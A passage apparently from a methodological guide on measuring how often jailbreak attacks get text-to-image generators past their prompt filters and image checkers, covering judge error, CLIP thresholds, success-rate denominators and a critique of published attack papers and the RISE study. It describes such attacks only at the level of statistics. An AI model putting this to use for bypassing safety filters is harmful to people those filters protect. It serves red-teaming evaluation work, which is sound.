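The formula also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the test pictures as on the labelled ones. This assumption can fail for an image checker, as in the example where sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests chatbots, acknowledges that its judge misses 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 37.9% of safe ones, so its absolute rates aren't precise. It argues that the judge is still stable enough to compare systems. This is reasonable if the errors are similar for every system, which an evaluator should check, given the results from NudeNet and Falconsai.

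### Judging whether the picture matches

CLIP similarity is the usual measure of semantic match, often with SneakyPrompt's threshold of 0.26. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues also required images to meet this threshold, one version of their attack went from 93 successes to 91 on SDXL and from 67 to 55 on Gemini 3 Pro, out of 95 prompts. If the threshold is a good test of whether an image shows the intended scene, counting every prohibited image as a success would have overstated how often an attacker on Gemini got that scene.

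The 0.26 threshold may be too strict for some prompts. Kil and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.268 for pictures that Stable Diffusion v1.4 drew from ordinary captions. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 39% of these pictures would fall below the threshold. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reports an average of 0.303 for a copy of the same generator retrained to forget guns. With the same spread, only about 8% would fall below the threshold. Different prompts or CLIP versions could explain the gap between the averages.

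A separate threshold for each request avoids some of this. The evaluator can use an unfiltered model to generate pictures that match the reference prompt and pictures that narrowly miss it, then choose a threshold between the two sets of scores. For "a cat asleep on a cushion", the right pictures might score 0.29 to 0.33 and pictures of rabbits 0.25 to 0.28. For the short prompt "a cat", the ranges might be 0.24 to 0.27 and 0.18 to 0.21. A single threshold of 0.26 would accept some of the rabbits for the first prompt and reject many of the cats for the second. Thresholds of 0.285 for the first and 0.225 for the second would separate the cats from the rabbits. If the two ranges overlap, CLIP isn't suitable for judging images for that request.

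Gao and colleagues found that CLIP scores between pictures and texts were low and varied little, so during their search they also compared each picture with reference pictures from an unfiltered copy of Stable Diffusion. This comparison can capture details that the prompt leaves out, but may favour pictures with the same colours and layout as the references. For their final results, they measured similarity with another model, BLIP. QF-PGD averaged 0.160, while their own attack averaged 0.417. Many of QF-PGD's pictures therefore probably did not match the prompts, even when Q16 flagged them.

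Another approach is to have a model caption the picture, then compare the caption with the reference prompt. A person can read the caption and see why the score was low, but the caption may leave out the detail that matters. For example, "A small animal asleep on a cushion" could describe either the cat or the rabbit.

A multimodal model can instead answer a separate question about each part of the request, such as whether there is a cat, whether it is asleep and whether it is on a cushion. The evaluator decides in advance which answers have to be yes. Only the first matters if the attacker wants any cat, but all three matter if the attacker wants the full scene. A single picture has to both contain the prohibited content and match the request. If one picture shows a cat in the snow and another shows a rabbit on a cushion, the attacker hasn't obtained the requested scene.

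The label "not relevant" in Kil and colleagues' evaluation is a much looser test. It applies to pictures that have nothing to do with the category being tested, including visual noise, and doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt. On this easier task, the volunteers agreed with the model on all 79 pictures it called irrelevant and found four more that it had missed.

### Calibrating a judge on human labels

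1. Write down the content rule with examples of borderline pictures. Ask about the match separately, and give raters an option for pictures that they can't identify.
2. Sample pictures that got past the safeguards in the actual test, covering every category, attack and safeguard. Include pictures that the judge flagged and pictures that it didn't, and record what share of each group was sampled.
3. Have at least three people label each picture independently, with their consent and the right to stop. They shouldn't know which attack or safeguard produced the picture, or what the judge decided. Use the majority label and report how often they agreed.
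4. Use some of the labelled pictures to choose the judge's threshold or instructions. Measure its errors on the rest, because a threshold usually looks better on the pictures used to choose it.
5. Calculate the sensitivity and false positive rate for each category, weighting the pictures by how they were sampled. If the rates differ clearly between attacks or safeguards, calculate them separately for those too.
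6. Correct the measured rate and give a range that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific reviewing, does this by repeatedly resampling both the test data and the judge's error rates.

The weighting in step 5 can make a large difference. Suppose a judge flags 185 of 2,000 delivered pictures. Raters label 100 of the flagged pictures and find 49 cats, then label 300 of the other 1,815 and find two. In the labelled sample, the judge caught 49 of 51 cats (96%) and wrongly flagged 51 of 349 other pictures (14.6%). With these unweighted error rates, the correction formula gives a negative rate.

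But the raters labelled more than half of the flagged pictures and only a sixth of the others. Scaling up each group's labels to cover all 2,000 pictures gives about 91 pictures of cats among the flagged pictures and 12 among the rest. The judge's sensitivity is therefore about 88%, its false positive rate is about 5%, and about 5.1% of delivered pictures show a cat. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends the same kind of weighting for content on online platforms. If the sensitivity and false positive rate are too close to each other for the correction to work, the evaluator can still use this scaled-up count from the human labels.

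## Calculating and reporting success rates

After the judge labels the pictures, the evaluator calculates the success rate by dividing one count by another. Researchers use different counts, and the choice can double or triple the result.

### One test, five rates

Take an invented service that forbids pictures of dogs and cats and has both a prompt filter and an image checker. A tester sends it 200 reference prompts unchanged. The service blocks 170 of them and answers the other 30 with a dog or a cat. The tester then rewrites each of the 170 blocked prompts and sends each new version once:

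- 102 pass the prompt filter
- 68 of those also give a picture that passes the image checker
- 51 of the 68 pictures show a dog or a cat
- 34 of the 51 also show the scene in the reference prompt

| What counts as a success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The rewritten prompt passes the prompt filter | 102 / 170 | 60% |
| The user receives a picture | 68 / 170 | 40% |
| The picture is prohibited | 51 / 170 | 30% |
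| The picture is prohibited and matches the request | 34 / 170 | 20% |
| The request gives a prohibited picture, plain or rewritten | (30 + 51) / 200 | 40.5% |

The second and last rates are almost equal, but they count different things. The 40% includes 17 harmless pictures, while the 40.5% includes 30 requests that needed no attack. The third row is A/K from the baseline check, which is the attack's success rate on blocked prompts. The last row is (D + A)/N from the same check, which is the service's overall exposure.

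A success rate depends on its denominator as well as its numerator. The same 51 pictures give a rate of 25.5% over all 200 reference prompts, 30% over the blocked ones, 50% over the rewritten prompts that pass the prompt filter, and 75% over the pictures that reach the user.

### How three attack papers count

In the first version of *SneakyPrompt*, Yang and colleagues defined the bypass rate as the number of prompts that pass the filter and keep the prohibited subject, divided by the total number of queries. For prompts newly found by the search, they later redefined it as the number that pass the filter divided by the number of prompts, whether or not the images show the prohibited subject.

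If the tester in the example had needed ten queries per blocked prompt (1,700 in all) to reach the same counts, the first formula would give 51 / 1,700 = 3% and the second 68 / 170 = 40%. Taken literally, the first formula combines how often prompts succeed with how many queries they take. Every prompt eventually passed Stable Diffusion's own checker, after 9.51 queries on average, but the first formula could not have given more than about 10.5% (1 / 9.51). Yang and colleagues may have used "queries" to mean prompts.

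The second formula is easier to interpret, but the picture's content has to be measured separately. The reported figure for the hand-written prompts of Rando and colleagues also rose between the versions, from 23.51% to 33.30%. Dropping the condition on content may explain some of that rise.

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, also separate the two measurements. Their ASR is the share of attack prompts that pass the detector, and their semantic consistency score measures how closely the pictures match the original requests. On DALL·E 3, their attack had an ASR of 72% and a consistency of 0.360. In the invented test, the ASR would be 60% if "the detector" meant the prompt filter and 40% if it meant the whole system. The paper's definition of a safety checker covers both parts, although the attack mainly targets the prompt filter.

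An average consistency score can't show how many prompts both passed and matched. An older attack in the same comparison had the same consistency on DALL·E 3, 0.360, but its ASR was only 14%. Neither consistency nor ASR establishes that a picture is prohibited. On the open model SDXL, all five attacks had an ASR of 100%, which suggests that nothing in that set-up was blocking prompts, so those scores are very weak evidence about the attacks.

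Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for harmful requests among their 1,000 prompts. It missed 12.2% of the original prompts and 43.8% of the rewritten ones. The success rate on blocked prompts is the share of the 878 originals caught by GPT-4o that got through after rewriting, not the 31.6-point difference between the two miss rates. Between 316 and 438 of those prompts got through, or 36% to 50%. Finding the exact rate would require tracking each prompt from its original to its rewritten form.

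### Multiplying rates

In *JANUS*, Zheng and colleagues divide the process into two steps. The text attack success rate (TASR) is the share of adversarial prompts that pass the text filter. The image attack success rate (IASR-N) covers only the prompts that passed. It is the share for which at least one of N pictures gets past the image filter and a separate detector classifies that picture as unsafe. The overall rate is the product:

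ASR-N = TASR × IASR-N

With one image per prompt, the invented test has a TASR of 102 / 170 = 60% and an IASR-1 of 51 / 102 = 50%. Their product is 30%, which equals 51 / 170 because the 102 cancels out. Semantic match is again scored separately.

Reporting the steps separately helps developers see which filter is failing, but readers can easily mistake the conditional rate for the overall one. In their discussion of Midjourney, Zheng and colleagues give their method's ASR-8 as 6.20%, but their results table lists 6.20% as the IASR-8 and 2.59% as the ASR-8.

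Many of the overall rates in the paper also differ from the products. These are the figures for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with eight pictures per prompt:

| Attack | TASR | IASR-8 | Product | Published ASR-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JANUS | 94.25% | 46.65% | 44.0% | 43.15% |
| QFA | 37.00% | 28.65% | 10.6% | 25.30% |
| Perception-guided Jailbreak | 32.75% | 41.21% | 13.5% | 17.15% |
| SneakyPrompt | 34.00% | 31.00% | 10.5% | 11.24% |

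JANUS ranks first either way, and its lead is larger if the products are correct. But QFA, the previous best according to the paper's summary, would then fall from second place to third.

One possible explanation is the order of averaging. Zheng and colleagues made ten variants of each of 200 reference prompts. Suppose there were only two reference prompts. Every variant of the first prompt passes the text filter and then succeeds, while every variant of the second fails at the text filter, so that prompt gets an image rate of zero. The text and image rates both average 50%, and their product is 25%, even though half of the variants succeeded. Adding up the counts across prompts before dividing avoids the problem.

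The paper also reports two overall rates for the full method on DALL·E 3: 3.39% in the main comparison and 1.39% in a test of the method's components. Multiplying the separate rates from each test gives 1.6% and 1.7%, so the underlying measurements may agree more closely than the published totals. The raw counts would show which total is right.

### Several pictures per prompt

ASR-N allows N pictures per prompt and needs only one success. If a prompt has a probability q of succeeding with each picture, and the pictures are independent, its chance of at least one success is:

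1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With q = 10% and four pictures, this is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4%. ASR-N for a set of prompts is the average of these chances, so it depends on how q varies between prompts. In each column of this table, 10% of single pictures succeed:

| Pictures per prompt | Every prompt succeeds 10% of the time | A fifth of prompts succeed half the time, the rest never | A tenth of prompts always succeed, the rest never |
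|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 18.8% | 10% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 19.9% | 10% |

Converting an ASR-4 into an ASR-1, or the reverse, therefore requires data on individual prompts. Real prompts tend to fall between the extremes. For JANUS on Stable Diffusion 3.5, 17.30% of passing prompts succeeded with one picture, 37.01% with four and 46.65% with eight. If every prompt had the same 17.30% chance per picture, the rates would have been 53% with four pictures and 78% with eight.

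In the invented test, generating four pictures per prompt instead of one would not change the prompt filter's 60% pass rate. The ASR-4 would be 30%, the same as the ASR-1, if half of the passing prompts always produced a prohibited picture and the rest never did. It would be about 56% if each passing prompt had a 50% chance of producing a prohibited picture on each attempt (0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁴)).

Some services limit how small N can be. Midjourney returns at least four pictures for each prompt, so Zheng and colleagues do not report an ASR-1 for it.

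### How precise the rate is

The tester's 170 prompts are a sample of all the blocked requests they might have rewritten, and another sample would have given a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval works well for rates, including low ones. With p as the measured rate, n as the number of prompts and z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

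For 51 successes in 170 prompts, the interval runs from 23.6% to 37.3%. For the 34 successes that also match the request, it runs from 14.7% to 26.6%. If the attack had failed every time, the interval would run from 0% to 2.2%, so the true success rate could still be 2%.

A second attack that succeeded on 61 of the same 170 prompts (35.9%) would have an interval of 29.1% to 43.3%, which overlaps with the first attack's interval. The tester can learn more from the prompts on which only one attack worked. If the first attack alone worked on 2 prompts and the second alone worked on 12, the second is probably better. If the counts are 40 and 50, the difference could easily be luck.

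The n in the formula has to be the number of independent trials. Pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so four pictures for each of the 170 prompts don't amount to 680 independent trials. Using n = 680 instead of n = 170 would halve the width of the interval. But if all four pictures from a prompt always had the same result, the extra 510 pictures would add no information.

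An interval also covers only sampling error. Huang and colleagues' attack on DALL·E 3 had an ASR of 72% on 100 prompts, with an interval of about 62% to 80%. In their larger test, with 1,000 prompts split equally among the same five categories, the average was 83.6%. If they drew the smaller set at random, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The choice of the 100 prompts or a change in the service may have contributed, but neither could be detected from the counts alone.

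### RISE as a worked case

In September 2026 the AI security company White Circle published *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of commercial image generators that illustrates most of these choices. It tested generators including OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, using software that writes and improves attack prompts automatically.

White Circle has a commercial interest in the result. Its *AI Safety for Creative Tools* advertises a service that tests and secures generative AI, and weak safeguards make that service easier to sell. According to Infobae, White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, also argues that governments should require independent third-party evaluations. He may well be right, but his company could profit from such a rule. This interest is a reason to look closely at the definitions, which the paper describes unusually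 well.

The main content category was female nudity, which all the tested systems prohibit. For each system, the software could make up to 2,500 calls in a search stage, then up to 1,500 in a second stage that reused the best search results. It sent each prompt three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a multimodal model from Google, scored every picture from 0 to 1 against a written criterion. A prompt succeeded if at least one picture reached 0.7, so the rate is an ASR-3. People then reviewed the successes, and the "human" figures below count only prompts with at least one picture they confirmed as an explicit violation.

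| System | Search stage: judge | Search stage: human | Second stage: judge | Second stage: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.84% | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.28% | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 (default moderation) | 2.32% | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |

Any of the four figures for DALL·E 3 could be reported as the success rate. Kharlapenko and colleagues use the human figure from the second stage, up to 13%, as their headline result. They were clearly right to choose it over the judge's figure, because human reviewers rejected between a third and a half of the prompts that Gemini counted as successes in that stage.

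The second-stage success rate suits an attacker who already has the results of the search, but an attacker without them must also run the search. If each stage used its full budget, the software tried about 833 prompts in the first stage and 500 in the second. Over both stages, about 8.2% of the prompts succeeded on DALL·E 3, 7.1% on Nano Banana 2 and 2.2% on GPT-Image-2, or roughly 36, 42 and 138 calls per successful prompt.

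These denominators count prompts that the software wrote from only three to five short scene descriptions per category, rather than requests that somebody wanted to fulfil. The software produced hundreds of prompts this way, so a rate of 13.33% doesn't mean that an attacker would fail to get a picture for 87% of requests. The main result counts pictures whether or not they match the scene description. It corresponds most closely to the 30% in the invented test, although the software didn't start with a set of individually blocked reference prompts.

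The success rates based on human review are more likely to be too low than too high. The reviewers counted borderline pictures as failures, and they normally didn't see prohibited pictures that Gemini scored below 0.7. On a separate set of labelled nude pictures, Gemini missed about 30% of the explicit violations from DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2, and 9% of those from Nano Banana 2. However, the reviewers belonged to the research team and worked with minimal guidance, so outside reviewers might have judged some pictures differently.

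Kharlapenko and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these rates, but they point out that any intervals should be calculated from the number of prompts, not the number of calls. With 500 prompts, the Wilson interval for the second stage would be about 10.6% to 16.6% for DALL·E 3, 7.2% to 12.4% for Nano Banana 2 and 2.0% to 5.2% for GPT-Image-2. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the second-stage prompts aren't independent. They all build on the same five search results, and another search might have found better or worse results.

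### Agreement and results by category

The team labelled about 1,300 pictures as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation. Three or four people usually labelled each picture. Their agreement, shown as Fleiss' kappa in the next table, was moderate for nudity and lower for everything else. The four lower values come from pictures made by DALL·E 3.

| Category | Kappa | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
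|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.46–0.57 | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.38 | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 0.37 | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Suicide | 0.34 | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| Hate | 0.24 | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |

Human reviewers determined the success rates for nudity and the 0.9% rate for self-injury on DALL·E 3. For the other rates, Kharlapenko and colleagues multiplied the share of prompts that the judge, Gemini, counted as successes by its precision on a labelled sample. On Nano Banana 2, Gemini counted 54.9% of the graphic violence prompts and 50.5% of the self-injury prompts as successes. Its precision was 38% for violence and 93% for self-injury, so the adjusted rate for violence is 20.9%, lower than the 47.0% for self-injury.

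This adjustment removes false alarms but, unlike the full correction for judge error, doesn't add back pictures the judge missed. It also applies a precision measured on single pictures to prompts that had three chances each. Some of the samples were also small. For hate on GPT-Image-2, one person labelled 30 pictures in the range that counts as a success, and the precision was 60%. With so few pictures, the true precision could plausibly be from 42% to 75%, which would put the adjusted rate between 22% and 39%.

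The table doesn't support a single ranking of the three systems. DALL·E 3 has the highest rate for nudity and by far the lowest for self-injury. The low self-injury rate may be partly due to the attack, because a different language model wrote the self-injury and violence prompts for DALL·E 3.

### Retesting earlier attacks

Kharlapenko and colleagues also reran earlier attacks. On older open models, *SneakyPrompt* matched its published success rate of 100%, and the attack by Huang and colleagues reached 96%, compared with the published 100%. On DALL·E 3, people confirmed no successes for either attack.

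For the second attack on DALL·E 3, Huang and colleagues had reported that 72% of prompts passed the detector, whereas Kharlapenko and colleagues found that 0% produced an explicitly prohibited picture. Besides this difference in what was measured, OpenAI may have changed its filters between the two tests. The repeat also wasn't exact, because the original prompts weren't public and Kharlapenko and colleagues had to use a different language model to rewrite prompts. The contrast shows that the published rate can't be used as a rate of prohibited pictures, but it doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

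Another comparison changes both the judge and the denominator. An attack called RPG-RT, run on DALL·E 3, succeeded for 17 of 33 prompts (52%) when scored with NudeNet. Gemini flagged 3 violating pictures in 990 calls from the same run (0.3%). Those pictures came from at most three prompts, so the comparable figure is at most 9% of prompts. The drop from 52% is still large, and most of the successes NudeNet counted do seem to be false alarms, but comparing 52% with 0.3% greatly exaggerates the drop.

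### Newer versions and press reports

White Circle later tested newer versions of two of the systems. EURweb, citing Startup Fortune, reports a success rate of 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1, up from 9.5% for Nano Banana 2, and 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, up from 3.3% for GPT-Image-2.

If each rate came from about 500 independent prompts, neither increase is likely to be due to chance. The cause is unknown. EURweb mentions possible changes to the generators or their moderation, but the attack may have changed too. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that the results of one search can give a later search on a new system a head start, so a newer system could have a higher rate even if its safeguards were no weaker. Testing the old and new versions with the same fixed set of prompts would remove this difference in the attack, although choosing prompts that had succeeded on the old version would bias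 the comparison in favour of the new one.

Press coverage has also changed the meaning of the figures. Infobae reported that researchers got OpenAI's image generators to produce unauthorised explicit content in 13% of attempts. That rate applies only to DALL·E 3, while the rate for GPT-Image-2 was about a quarter as high. Each "attempt" was also a prompt with three chances to produce an explicit picture. The rate per call for DALL·E 3 was between 4.4%, if each successful prompt gave one explicit picture, and 13.3%, if each gave three.

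The highest of the three headline rates is for DALL·E 3, which OpenAI's customers could no longer use when the paper appeared. OpenAI had retired the model on 12 May 2026, according to a note on Promptfoo's *Automated Jailbreaking Techniques with DALL-E* (2024).

### A checklist for reporting

Infobae also quotes Kharlapenko's warning that image generators have no agreed minimum standard for this kind of test. Until one exists, a report should state at least the following:

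- **Counts at every step.** Give the number of reference prompts, how many the system blocked when they were sent unchanged, how many rewritten prompts passed each filter, how many pictures were prohibited and how many matched the request. In the invented test these are 200, 170, 102, 68, 51 and 34.
- **The formula for the headline rate.** Name the numerator and the denominator, and say whether the denominator counts reference prompts, rewritten prompts, queries or pictures.
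- **Conditional rates.** Label any rate that covers only the prompts that passed an earlier step, and give the overall rate next to it.
- **Pictures per prompt.** State N and whether blocked attempts count towards it. Give the share of single pictures that succeed as well as ASR-N.
- **Results without an attack.** Report what the plain prompts achieved with the same number of attempts.
- **The cost of the search.** Say whether the rate includes prompts tried during the search, and give the total number of queries.
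- **Uncertainty.** Give an interval, the unit it is based on and the number of complete runs.
- **The judge.** Name the model, threshold and written criterion, with error rates and human agreement for each category. Say whether people reviewed all the pictures or only those that the judge flagged.
- **Separate results.** Break the rates down by category and system, including those on which the attack failed.
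- **Versions and dates.** Identify the generator, its moderation setting and the first and last day of testing. When comparing versions, say whether the attack stayed the same.
- **Interests and access.** Say who paid for the test and what they sell, and which prompts, code and labels other researchers can obtain to check it.
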